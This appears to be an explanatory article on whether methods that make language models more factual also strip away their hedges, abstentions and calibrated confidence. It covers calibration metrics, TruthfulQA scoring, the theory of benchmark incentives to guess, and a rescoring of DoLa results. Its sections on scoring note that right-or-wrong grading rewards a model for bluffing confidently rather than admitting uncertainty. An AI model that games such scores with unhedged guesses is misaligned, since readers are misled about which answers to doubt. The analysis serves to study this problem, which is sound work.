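# Do methods that make language models more factual also make them sound more certain than they should?

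## What it means for a model to lose its uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt and the words written so far, it gives each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out. For a question $q$ and an answer of three tokens, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, that means

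$$P(a_1 a_2 a_3 \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times P(a_3 \mid q, a_1, a_2)$$

The formula does not refer to truth. Training on large amounts of text makes many true answers probable, but it also leads the model to give fluent, specific replies to questions whose answers it never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows how unsure the model was, but each reply gave a date without any sign of doubt.

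A factuality intervention is a change to a model's decoding, activations or training that aims to reduce such false statements. Leaving aside systems that look facts up, there are four main families:

- Decoding methods change the rule that picks the next token. DoLa, an example that Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes, compares the predictions of the model's final layer with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens that gained probability in between.
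- Activation steering changes the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found the components whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, then pushed them in the "true" direction at every token.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, or on pairs of a better and a worse answer.
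- Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Papers on these methods usually report how many false statements remain. People reading a model's output also need to know which statements to doubt. A method could reduce the number of false statements but also remove the hedges, refusals and calibrated probabilities that would have helped readers identify the remaining ones.

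### Four things an intervention can change

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869, but the model replies "I think it was 1867". When the person asks twenty more times, the model answers 1867 eight times and gives other years the rest of the time. An intervention could change any one of four things.

| What changes | Reply | Repeats that agree |
|---|---|---|
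| Nothing yet | "I think it was 1867." | 40% |
| Which answer the model gives | "I think it was 1869." | 40% |
| The probability behind the answer | "I think it was 1867." | 95% |
| The words that qualify it | "It was 1867." | 40% |
| The decision to answer at all | "I don't know." | 40% say 1867 if pressed |

Only the corrected year gives the reader a true answer. The jump from 40% to 95% doesn't change the text the reader sees, but software that checks a model's consistency before trusting it would now accept the error. If the model drops "I think", the software would still catch the problem but the reader would not.

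Real interventions seldom change only one of these, though some experiments come close. For probability, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with versions further trained to follow instructions, using about 22,000 factual questions. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors, meaning errors to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. For Mistral-7B, errors of all kinds rose by about a fifth, from 10,622 to 12,971, while near-certain errors rose from 97 to 1,366. The chat format explains part of the increase. When three tuned models were given the same bare prompts as their base versions, the increase shrank, but near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common. The study tested general instruction training, not a factuality intervention, so it is not evidence of a trade-off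 between factuality and uncertainty. It does show that training can greatly raise the probability a model gives its errors while the number of errors rises much less.

A model's wording can also change separately from its distribution of answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on their own sampled answers with hedges added, a procedure designed to change the phrasing but not the distribution. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a single direction in a model's activations that controls how much it hedges. Adding the direction makes the wording more doubtful, and subtracting it makes the wording less doubtful. The paper also reports how closely hedging by Llama 3.1 8B correlated with disagreement among its repeated answers.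 The correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.05 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, so readers could infer almost nothing from a hedge on PopQA about how unsure the model was.

How often a model answers should be measured separately from how often its answers are right. Huang distinguishes coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, from the error rate among attempted answers, and multiplies the two to get errors per question asked. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, refusing a random half of them would cut its errors per question from 30% to 15%. Its attempted accuracy, the share of attempted answers that are right, would stay at 70%.

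### Calibration, discrimination and faithful uncertainty

To measure uncertainty, researchers need to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. They may take the confidence from token probabilities or from a number in the text ("I am 80% sure"), or infer it from hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable. A model can have good token probabilities and bad stated ones, or the reverse, and users see only the text.

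Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

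The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

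These measures can differ even on ten questions. Suppose a model gets six right and four wrong, and its answers stay fixed while its confidence varies.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% and 60% on the same two groups | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
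| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is right 60% of the time, so its single bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and its ECE is zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. A reader with time to check only four of the ten answers can't use the confidences to choose which four. The Brier score partly reflects this, since it is 0.24 for this model and a better 0.20 for the model that assigns 80% and 40%. The second model's AUROC is calculated by comparing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. This separation is modest but realistic, since the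 AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected from earlier studies of factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

Adding 20 points to every confidence gives 100% and 60%. The ranking of the answers is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.71, but ECE rises to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.24. The model with "60%" on everything has the same Brier score, although it is calibrated and cannot rank its answers, while this one ranks them but is overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) points to the reason, which is that the Brier score combines calibration and resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) with the unavoidable spread of right and wrong outcomes. The distinction matters for any intervention, because someone who knows that a model is 20 points too confident can subtract 20 points, but nobody can recover a lost ranking. The bottom row, with 100% on everything, is roughly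 what a reader gets from prose with no hedges.

Faithful uncertainty leaves truth out of the comparison and asks whether the words match the model's internal state, answer by answer. The definition comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For each assertion $A$ in a reply, they estimate the model's confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. Decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability a reader would give the assertion going by the wording alone. Over all the assertions $\mathcal{A}$ in the reply,

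$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

In the canal example, 40% of the repeated answers agree with the reply. If a reader takes "I think it was 1867" to mean 60% confidence and "It was 1867" to mean 100%, the hedged reply scores 0.8 and the unhedged one 0.4.

If an intervention raises agreement on 1867 to 95%, the unhedged reply scores 0.95 for faithfulness even though the year is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", because the words match the model's internal state. But if the intervention itself made the model repeat one wrong year, it raised the faithfulness score while making the internal state a worse guide to the truth. Evaluations that use a faithfulness score therefore also need a measure of calibration or discrimination.

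A model that is always decisive would score well on questions where its answers rarely vary. To correct for this, the 2024 paper averages faithfulness evenly across levels of confidence, which gives an always-decisive model a score of 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models it tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and produced no hedges.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Many papers count any false answer as a hallucination. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), for example, formally defines a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable ones, even if it partly overlaps with a correct answer. Other researchers reserve the word for confident errors. Kalai and colleagues write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", and Yona, Geva and Matias argue that an error with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis, not a hallucination.

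Researchers have not settled how hallucination relates to uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said they had done so in their own work.

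An intervention can appear to reduce or increase hallucinations depending on whether hedged errors are counted. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong, 25 of them with a hedge and 15 without. After an intervention, it might get 32 wrong, 4 with a hedge and 28 without. The total number of errors would fall by a fifth, but the number of confident errors would nearly double.

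The stricter definition also has a loophole, because a model could eliminate its confident errors by hedging every answer, even the correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias concede that uniform hedging gives the reader no signal. Counting confident errors is useful only alongside a count of needless hedges on correct answers.

"Confident" is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues call a reply confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whereas Huang and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.95. If a model wrongly answers "It was 1867" and 40% of its repeated answers agree, the error could be confident by its wording but uncertain by its probability. Below, a confident error means a false answer that gives the reader no sign it may be wrong.

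### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

Many of the early results on factuality interventions used the TruthfulQA benchmark, so its scoring rules affect what those results can show. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Each answer gets two scores.

An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" scores the full 1.0 for truthfulness. Informativeness measures whether the answer reduces the uncertainty the question raised, and on that scale "I have no comment" scores 0.1. (It scores 1.0 if the question has no answer yet, such as who won the 2032 presidential election.) "Seven years of bad luck" is false but informative. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) explain that declining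 to comment avoids false information but does not try to answer the question.

A model can score high on truthfulness by declining to answer. Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Compared with the default prompt, the share of truthful answers rose from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from uninformative replies.

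Researchers often report truth and informativeness jointly so that a model can't score well just by abstaining. Li and colleagues used the product of the two as their main metric so that repeating "I have no comment" would not earn a high score. The truth score alone ranks a wrong answer below an abstention, but the joint score counts both as failures, which removes the penalty for guessing. If a model turns ten abstentions into six right answers and four wrong ones, its joint score rises by six answers while its truth score falls by four, and a paper that reports only the joint score will show an improvement.

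The headline percentages also fail to record hedges. Human raters give a hedged truth 0.8 for truth and a hedged falsehood 0.2, but the percentages split all scores at 0.5, so the first counts simply as true and the second as false. An intervention could delete every "I'm not sure, but" from a model's answers without changing the percentage of true answers. The unrounded scores do reflect hedges, though sometimes oddly. A hedged answer gets 0.7 for informativeness, so when the two scores are multiplied, a hedged falsehood (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14) scores higher than "I have no comment" on an answerable question (1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10).

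### What counts as a trade

An intervention trades uncertainty for factuality when the model makes fewer errors per question asked, but expresses less uncertainty on the questions it now gets wrong than it did on those same questions before. The model may drop a hedge, state a higher probability, or answer where it used to abstain. The worst case is a model that used to say "I don't know" and now states a falsehood without hedging.

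The words "those same questions" matter because the hedged share of errors can fall even when no error loses its hedge. Take the model with 40 errors, 25 of them hedged, and suppose an intervention teaches it the right answer to 15 of the hedged questions and changes nothing else. Of the 25 remaining errors, 10 are hedged, so the hedged share has dropped from 63% to 40%. The model would look more overconfident in a summary table, but the method has only failed to correct the confident errors. It hasn't traded hedging for accuracy. In the earlier version of the example, confident errors rose from 15 to 28, and correcting hedged errors can't explain that increase. At least 13 questions now get a confident wrong answer that didn't before, and only a question-by-question comparison can show whether they used to get a hedged error, an abstention or a right answer.

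Hedges also disappear for a good reason, when the model is no longer uncertain. If a model used to answer "I think it was 1867" but now answers "It was 1869", and gives 1869 nearly every time it is asked, counting the missing hedge as a loss would penalize an intervention that worked.

A correct answer without a hedge does not prove that the model has learned the answer. Suppose a model hedges ten answers, each of which it gives 60% of the time when asked repeatedly, and six are right. If an intervention removes the hedges and changes nothing else, the model now gives six right answers and four wrong ones without a hedge. Anyone who looks only at the six right answers will think the model has gained well-founded confidence. The test for real learning is accuracy on the questions the model used to hedge. If accuracy rises towards ten out of ten, the model no longer needs the hedges, but if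 it stays at six, the intervention has removed hedges that were accurate.

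## What theory predicts about guessing and hedging

### The incentive to guess

Most widely used benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

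Kalai and colleagues prove that, on any question a grader marks 0 or 1, at least one answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. They assume that there are finitely many plausible answers, that at least one of them earns the point, and that abstentions never do. Whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept, the probabilities of acceptance must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. The result describes the best way to score points, so it predicts what real models do only if developers train or select them by such scores.

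A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, while an abstention still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
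|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a target of 0.75, a model should answer when it is 80% sure and abstain when it is 60% sure. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

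Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state a confidence target, which sets the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses readily will outscore a more cautious one when the penalty turns out to be light, but not when it is heavy. If the instructions state the target, a single model can adjust to it and score best at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that target. They call this behavioural calibration. Whether current models follow such instructions has to be tested.

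All of this concerns abstention, and hedges work differently. If a grader gives "I think it was 1869" the same point as "It was 1869", the hedge doesn't affect the score. Training on that score alone would push a model to stop abstaining, but not to stop hedging. It would discourage hedging only if the grader marked hedged answers down. Kalai and colleagues leave hedges out of their formal model and concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are an incomplete set of categories.

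### Scores that reward an honest probability

A confidence target tests only whether a model's confidence $p$ is above or below the target $t$. At a target of 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A proper scoring rule scores the probability a model states, and the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right.

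The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $r$. Its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a model has probability $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $r$, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$. Lower scores are better, and the stated confidence affects only the second term, so the model does best by stating $r = p$. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 80% gives 0.28, and stating 100% gives 0.40. A right-or-wrong score gives 0.6 points on average in all three cases.

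Averaging a model's score over many confidence targets gives nearly the same result as the Brier score. The points can be rescaled so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, which leaves the break-even point at $t$. If $t$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence $r$ exceeds $t$, then a right answer earns $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(1-r)^2$ on average and a wrong one earns $-\tfrac12 r^2$. This is half a point for a right answer, minus half the Brier score. A test with many different targets therefore rewards an accurate probability, but a test with one fixed target does not.

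Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, also uses a proper scoring rule. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues show why this tends to produce a kind of calibration. They consider all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If we multiply the probabilities of those responses by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between how often the model produces those responses and how often they occur in the training text. If there is a gap, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Later training that scores answers only as right or wrong has no such correction.

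### Why matching the training text produces errors

The calibration that pretraining encourages is a match with the text, not with the truth. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that this match itself causes errors. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It rests on these simplifying assumptions:

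- The training text contains no falsehoods, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact.
- The documents are independent draws from a world that does not change, and the model writes without a prompt.
- Among plausible statements of the relevant kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. (A weaker version of the theorem allows limited differences.)

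In the theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in natural text. Some of that text would state facts the model never saw. To estimate how much, Kalai and Vempala use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing: count the facts that occur exactly once in the training data and divide by the size of the data. If many facts turned up only once, many others probably exist that did not turn up at all. The theorem then gives, with high probability,

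$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by more.

A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as natural text does. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the training data doesn't show which are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunch will be false. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that errs at no more than about this rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

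A model can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by abstaining, because abstaining makes it miscalibrated. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear once, and a model repeats birthdays it has seen 80% of the time and writes "I don't know" the other 20%. It makes no errors, but natural text would have contained new birthdays where the model abstains, so its miscalibration is about 0.20 and the minimum falls to zero. The 2025 paper extends the theorem to prompts and to training text that includes some abstentions. A calibrated model then abstains as often as the text does and still errs on the rest, so a model must abstain more often than the text to avoid the minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". In their summary for OpenAI, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable,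 because models can abstain.

The abstaining model counts as miscalibrated, even though each "I don't know" is accurate and misleads no one, because the theorem defines calibration by comparing a model's output with the frequency of statements in text. Calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with accuracy. The 2023 proof shows that a model can't produce new arbitrary facts as often as natural text does and also avoid false ones. It doesn't show that factual models must misstate their confidence, although the paper's title can be read that way.

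Kalai and Vempala point to an apparent example of a trade-off between hallucination and calibration. They reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, and they describe later training as reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. But they note that the exam measures a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem. A model could stop inventing facts without becoming overconfident about multiple-choice answers, so the theorem doesn't imply that GPT-4 had to become less calibrated on the exam.

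Giving up calibration does not prevent errors either. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) work with Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions and define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that hallucinates must innovate, and that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not solve this as long as the model still innovates. A model that becomes overconfident but keeps asserting unseen facts therefore does not become more accurate.

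The bound also predicts exact error rates poorly. Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They considered treating the inequality as an equation, with fitted weights for miscalibration and for facts seen once, but the weights varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

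Abstention removes errors without losing many correct answers only if the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Yona and colleagues argued in 2026 that models can't do this well enough. They collected AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85, including an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. They then ran a simulation to show how many correct answers are lost at such values.

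One simulation used 25,000 imaginary answers, 75% right and 25% wrong, each with a random confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that bad calibration could not explain the outcome. They had the imaginary model abstain whenever its confidence score was below a cutoff, and raised the cutoff until errors fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. By then the model had also discarded 52% of its right answers.

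The overlap accounts for the loss. Going from 25 errors per 100 questions to 5 means removing four-fifths of the wrong answers. With the distributions in the simulation, a share $(1-x)^{1.3}$ of wrong answers score above a cutoff $x$ before the adjustment, and that share falls to one-fifth at about $x = 0.71$. But a share $x^{1.8}$ of right answers score below the cutoff, which is about 54% and close to the 52% in the full simulation. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and they find that it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Per 100 questions, that gives:

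| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Cutoff, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 88% |
| Cutoff, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 92% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, so even after these losses the model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong on 12% of the questions it attempts. Getting that figure down to 5% on the same distributions would mean giving up about 97% of the right answers, though a result that extreme depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at very high confidence. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost, because it averages over every possible cutoff. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers plot the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining.

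The simulation shows what follows if discrimination stays at today's level. Yona and colleagues conjecture that it can't improve much. They support this with evidence that probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations to predict truth) generalize poorly to new kinds of questions, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite work that trained models to confess their own misconduct, which succeeded for intentional safety violations but not for hallucinations. This evidence could mean that models lack the information or that researchers lack good methods for extracting it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, also unproven, that models do represent truth internally and researchers need better probes. They reply that this would require a representation of truth that works for every obscure fact, which they doubt.

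### Does greater accuracy have to cost uncertainty?

A hypothetical model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of 40 others. It answers the 60 without hedging and can treat the other 40 in three ways.

| | Abstains on the 40 | Guesses without hedging | Guesses and adds "about 30% likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57 | 69 | 69 |
| Confident errors | 3 | 31 | 3 |
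| Hedged errors | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Score with a target of 0.75, ignoring hedges | 48 | −24 | −24 |
| Brier score, counting unhedged answers as 100% | – | 0.31 | 0.11 |

On a right-or-wrong benchmark, guessing beats abstaining by 12 points, so a developer who maximizes that score will remove the abstentions. The guesses earn the same 69 points with or without a warning. Likewise, any model that answers every question could attach honest probabilities to the same answers without changing its accuracy. An argument about accuracy alone therefore can't show that raising it must destroy honest uncertainty. But a developer can raise accuracy without rewarding honest uncertainty, and a right-or-wrong score won't stop hedges from disappearing if some other part of training discourages them.

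The table also shows a weakness in confidence targets. If the grader ignores hedges, the model that labels its guesses "about 30% likely" gets −24 points, the same as the model that bluffs. Training on that score would turn the labelled guesses into abstentions, and a reader would lose 12 right answers along with 28 wrong ones that were already labelled as uncertain. The Brier score avoids this because it uses the stated probability.

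Models can also become more accurate by learning more, which leaves them with less to hedge. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions so far have come from added knowledge rather than better awareness of what a model doesn't know. Learning more doesn't have to make a model drop hedges it still needs, but it doesn't make the model better at expressing uncertainty.

If the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 hedges below the cutoff instead of abstaining, all 75 right answers stay available and confident errors still fall from 25 to 5. Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is achievable even if their conjecture is true, because a model only needs to express its internal confidence, not identify which of its beliefs are false.

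The hedges are still of limited use because the model discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. In the simulation, it would hedge 59 answers, 39 of them right and 20 wrong. A reader who ignores every hedged answer loses the 39 right ones, just as if the model had abstained, and a reader who wants to keep them has to check all 59.

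## Experiments with decoding methods

Decoding methods change how a model picks each word without changing its weights, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of what the model already learned. If such a method also makes the model abstain less or assign higher probability to its errors, new knowledge can't be the cause.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes contrastive decoding as choosing the next token by maximizing the contrast between two probability distributions. DoLa, or "decoding by contrasting layers", applies this idea to factual accuracy. The published DoLa results include how often the model declined to comment, so they can be rescored.

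### How the two methods pick a word

Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to make generated text more fluent and coherent. It uses a large model, the "expert", and a small one, the "amateur". It scores each token by the logarithm of the expert's probability minus the logarithm of the amateur's, so a token scores high if the expert gives it a much higher probability than the amateur does. This largely cancels out faults that both models share, such as repetition.

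*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the small model with an early layer of the large one. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally computes next-token probabilities only from the last layer's output. Applying the same computation to an earlier layer gives a provisional prediction. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, predictions for easy words such as "the" barely changed after the middle layers, while predictions for names and dates kept changing until the last few. Chuang and colleagues took this as a sign that late layers add factual knowledge.

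For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. It computes the final layer's distribution, $q_N$, and the distributions of a set of candidate early layers.
2. It selects the early layer $M$ whose distribution, $q_M$, differs most from the final one. The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a kind of distance between probability distributions.
3. It discards every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
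4. It scores the remaining tokens by the log ratio of the two distributions and turns the scores back into probabilities.

As a formula, with $\alpha = 0.1$ for the cut-off,

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat p(x) = \frac{e^{F(x)}}{\sum_w e^{F(w)}}$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so each surviving token's new probability is proportional to the plain ratio $q_N/q_M$. The paper illustrates the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though Seattle is better known. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

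| Next word | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 5% | 45% | 9 | 82% |
| Seattle | 40% | 40% | 1 | 9% |
| Tacoma | 10% | 10% | 1 | 9% |
| Wednesday | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0% (below the cut-off) |

The final layer gave "Olympia" a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, and DoLa makes it nearly certain. Without the cut-off, "Wednesday" would have scored highest, because tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios.

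The formula does not depend on whether a word is true. Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened, and the final layer gives 40% to 1867, up from 4% in the early layer, and 35% to the correct year, 1869, up from 14%. The ratios of final to early probability are 10 for 1867 and 2.5 for 1869. If no other year passes the cut-off, DoLa raises the probability of the wrong year from 40% to 80%.

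The cut-off also sharpens predictions by itself. Once the top token has more than 10/11 (about 91%) of the probability, every other token falls below the cut-off of a tenth of the top token's probability, so DoLa gives the top token 100%. But the ratio can flatten a distribution or reverse the order of its tokens, so only experiments can show which effect dominates.

### What happened to "I have no comment"

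Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged the answers on TruthfulQA. The paper's main table includes the share of replies that were "I have no comment", with an arrow indicating that lower is better.

The table below rearranges those results. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the number of other true answers is the truthful total minus these replies. Ordinary decoding means greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Contrastive decoding has no 7B row because it used LLaMA-7B as its amateur model.

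| Model | Decoding | Other true answers | "I have no comment" | False | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 27.5% | 2.9% | 69.6% | 28% |
| | DoLa | 41.5% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 42% |
| 13B | Ordinary | 32.1% | 6.7% | 61.2% | 34% |
| | Contrastive | 35.0% | 20.3% | 44.7% | 44% |
| | DoLa | 46.7% | 2.1% | 51.2% | 48% |
| 33B | Ordinary | 24.4% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39% |
| | Contrastive | 18.8% | 62.7% | 18.5% | 50% |
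| | DoLa | 48.2% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 53% |
| 65B | Ordinary | 31.1% | 19.1% | 49.8% | 38% |
| | Contrastive | 30.4% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 55% |
| | DoLa | 49.5% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 52% |

DoLa reduced abstentions at every model size. At 7B, 13B and 65B it also reduced false answers. At 33B, false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%, or about 50 more of the benchmark's 817 questions. The 33B model's accuracy on the questions it attempted still improved from 39% to 53%, so the increase in errors came from attempting far more questions.

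These totals don't show how the answers to individual questions changed. At 33B, DoLa introduced new false answers to at least 6 in every 100 questions, and probably more, since it must also have corrected some of the model's old errors. At 13B, where the model had few abstentions to lose, errors fell by 10 points. If DoLa corrected as many at 33B, it must also have introduced new errors on about 16 in every 100 questions, most plausibly among the 30 in every 100 that no longer got "I have no comment". At 65B, too, some abstentions may have become false answers even though total errors fell.

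Chuang and colleagues present one such case as a counterexample to their method. Without DoLa, LLaMA-33B answered a question about the effects of red shoes with "I have no comment". With DoLa, it said that they "make it more difficult to hide, since they can be easily noticed", which the judge marked as informative but false. A human rater might be more lenient about this answer, and a few dozen such changes in grading would eliminate the increase in errors at 33B.

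### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Chuang and colleagues emphasize the share of answers that were both true and informative, which DoLa raised from 31.7% to 49.1% at 33B. That score gives wrong answers and abstentions the same zero. Suppose instead that each false answer costs $c$ times the credit for a right one. Ordinary decoding then wins when

$$31.7 - 37.5c > 49.1 - 43.6c, \quad\text{so}\quad c > \frac{17.4}{6.1} \approx 2.9$$

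This penalty corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.74.

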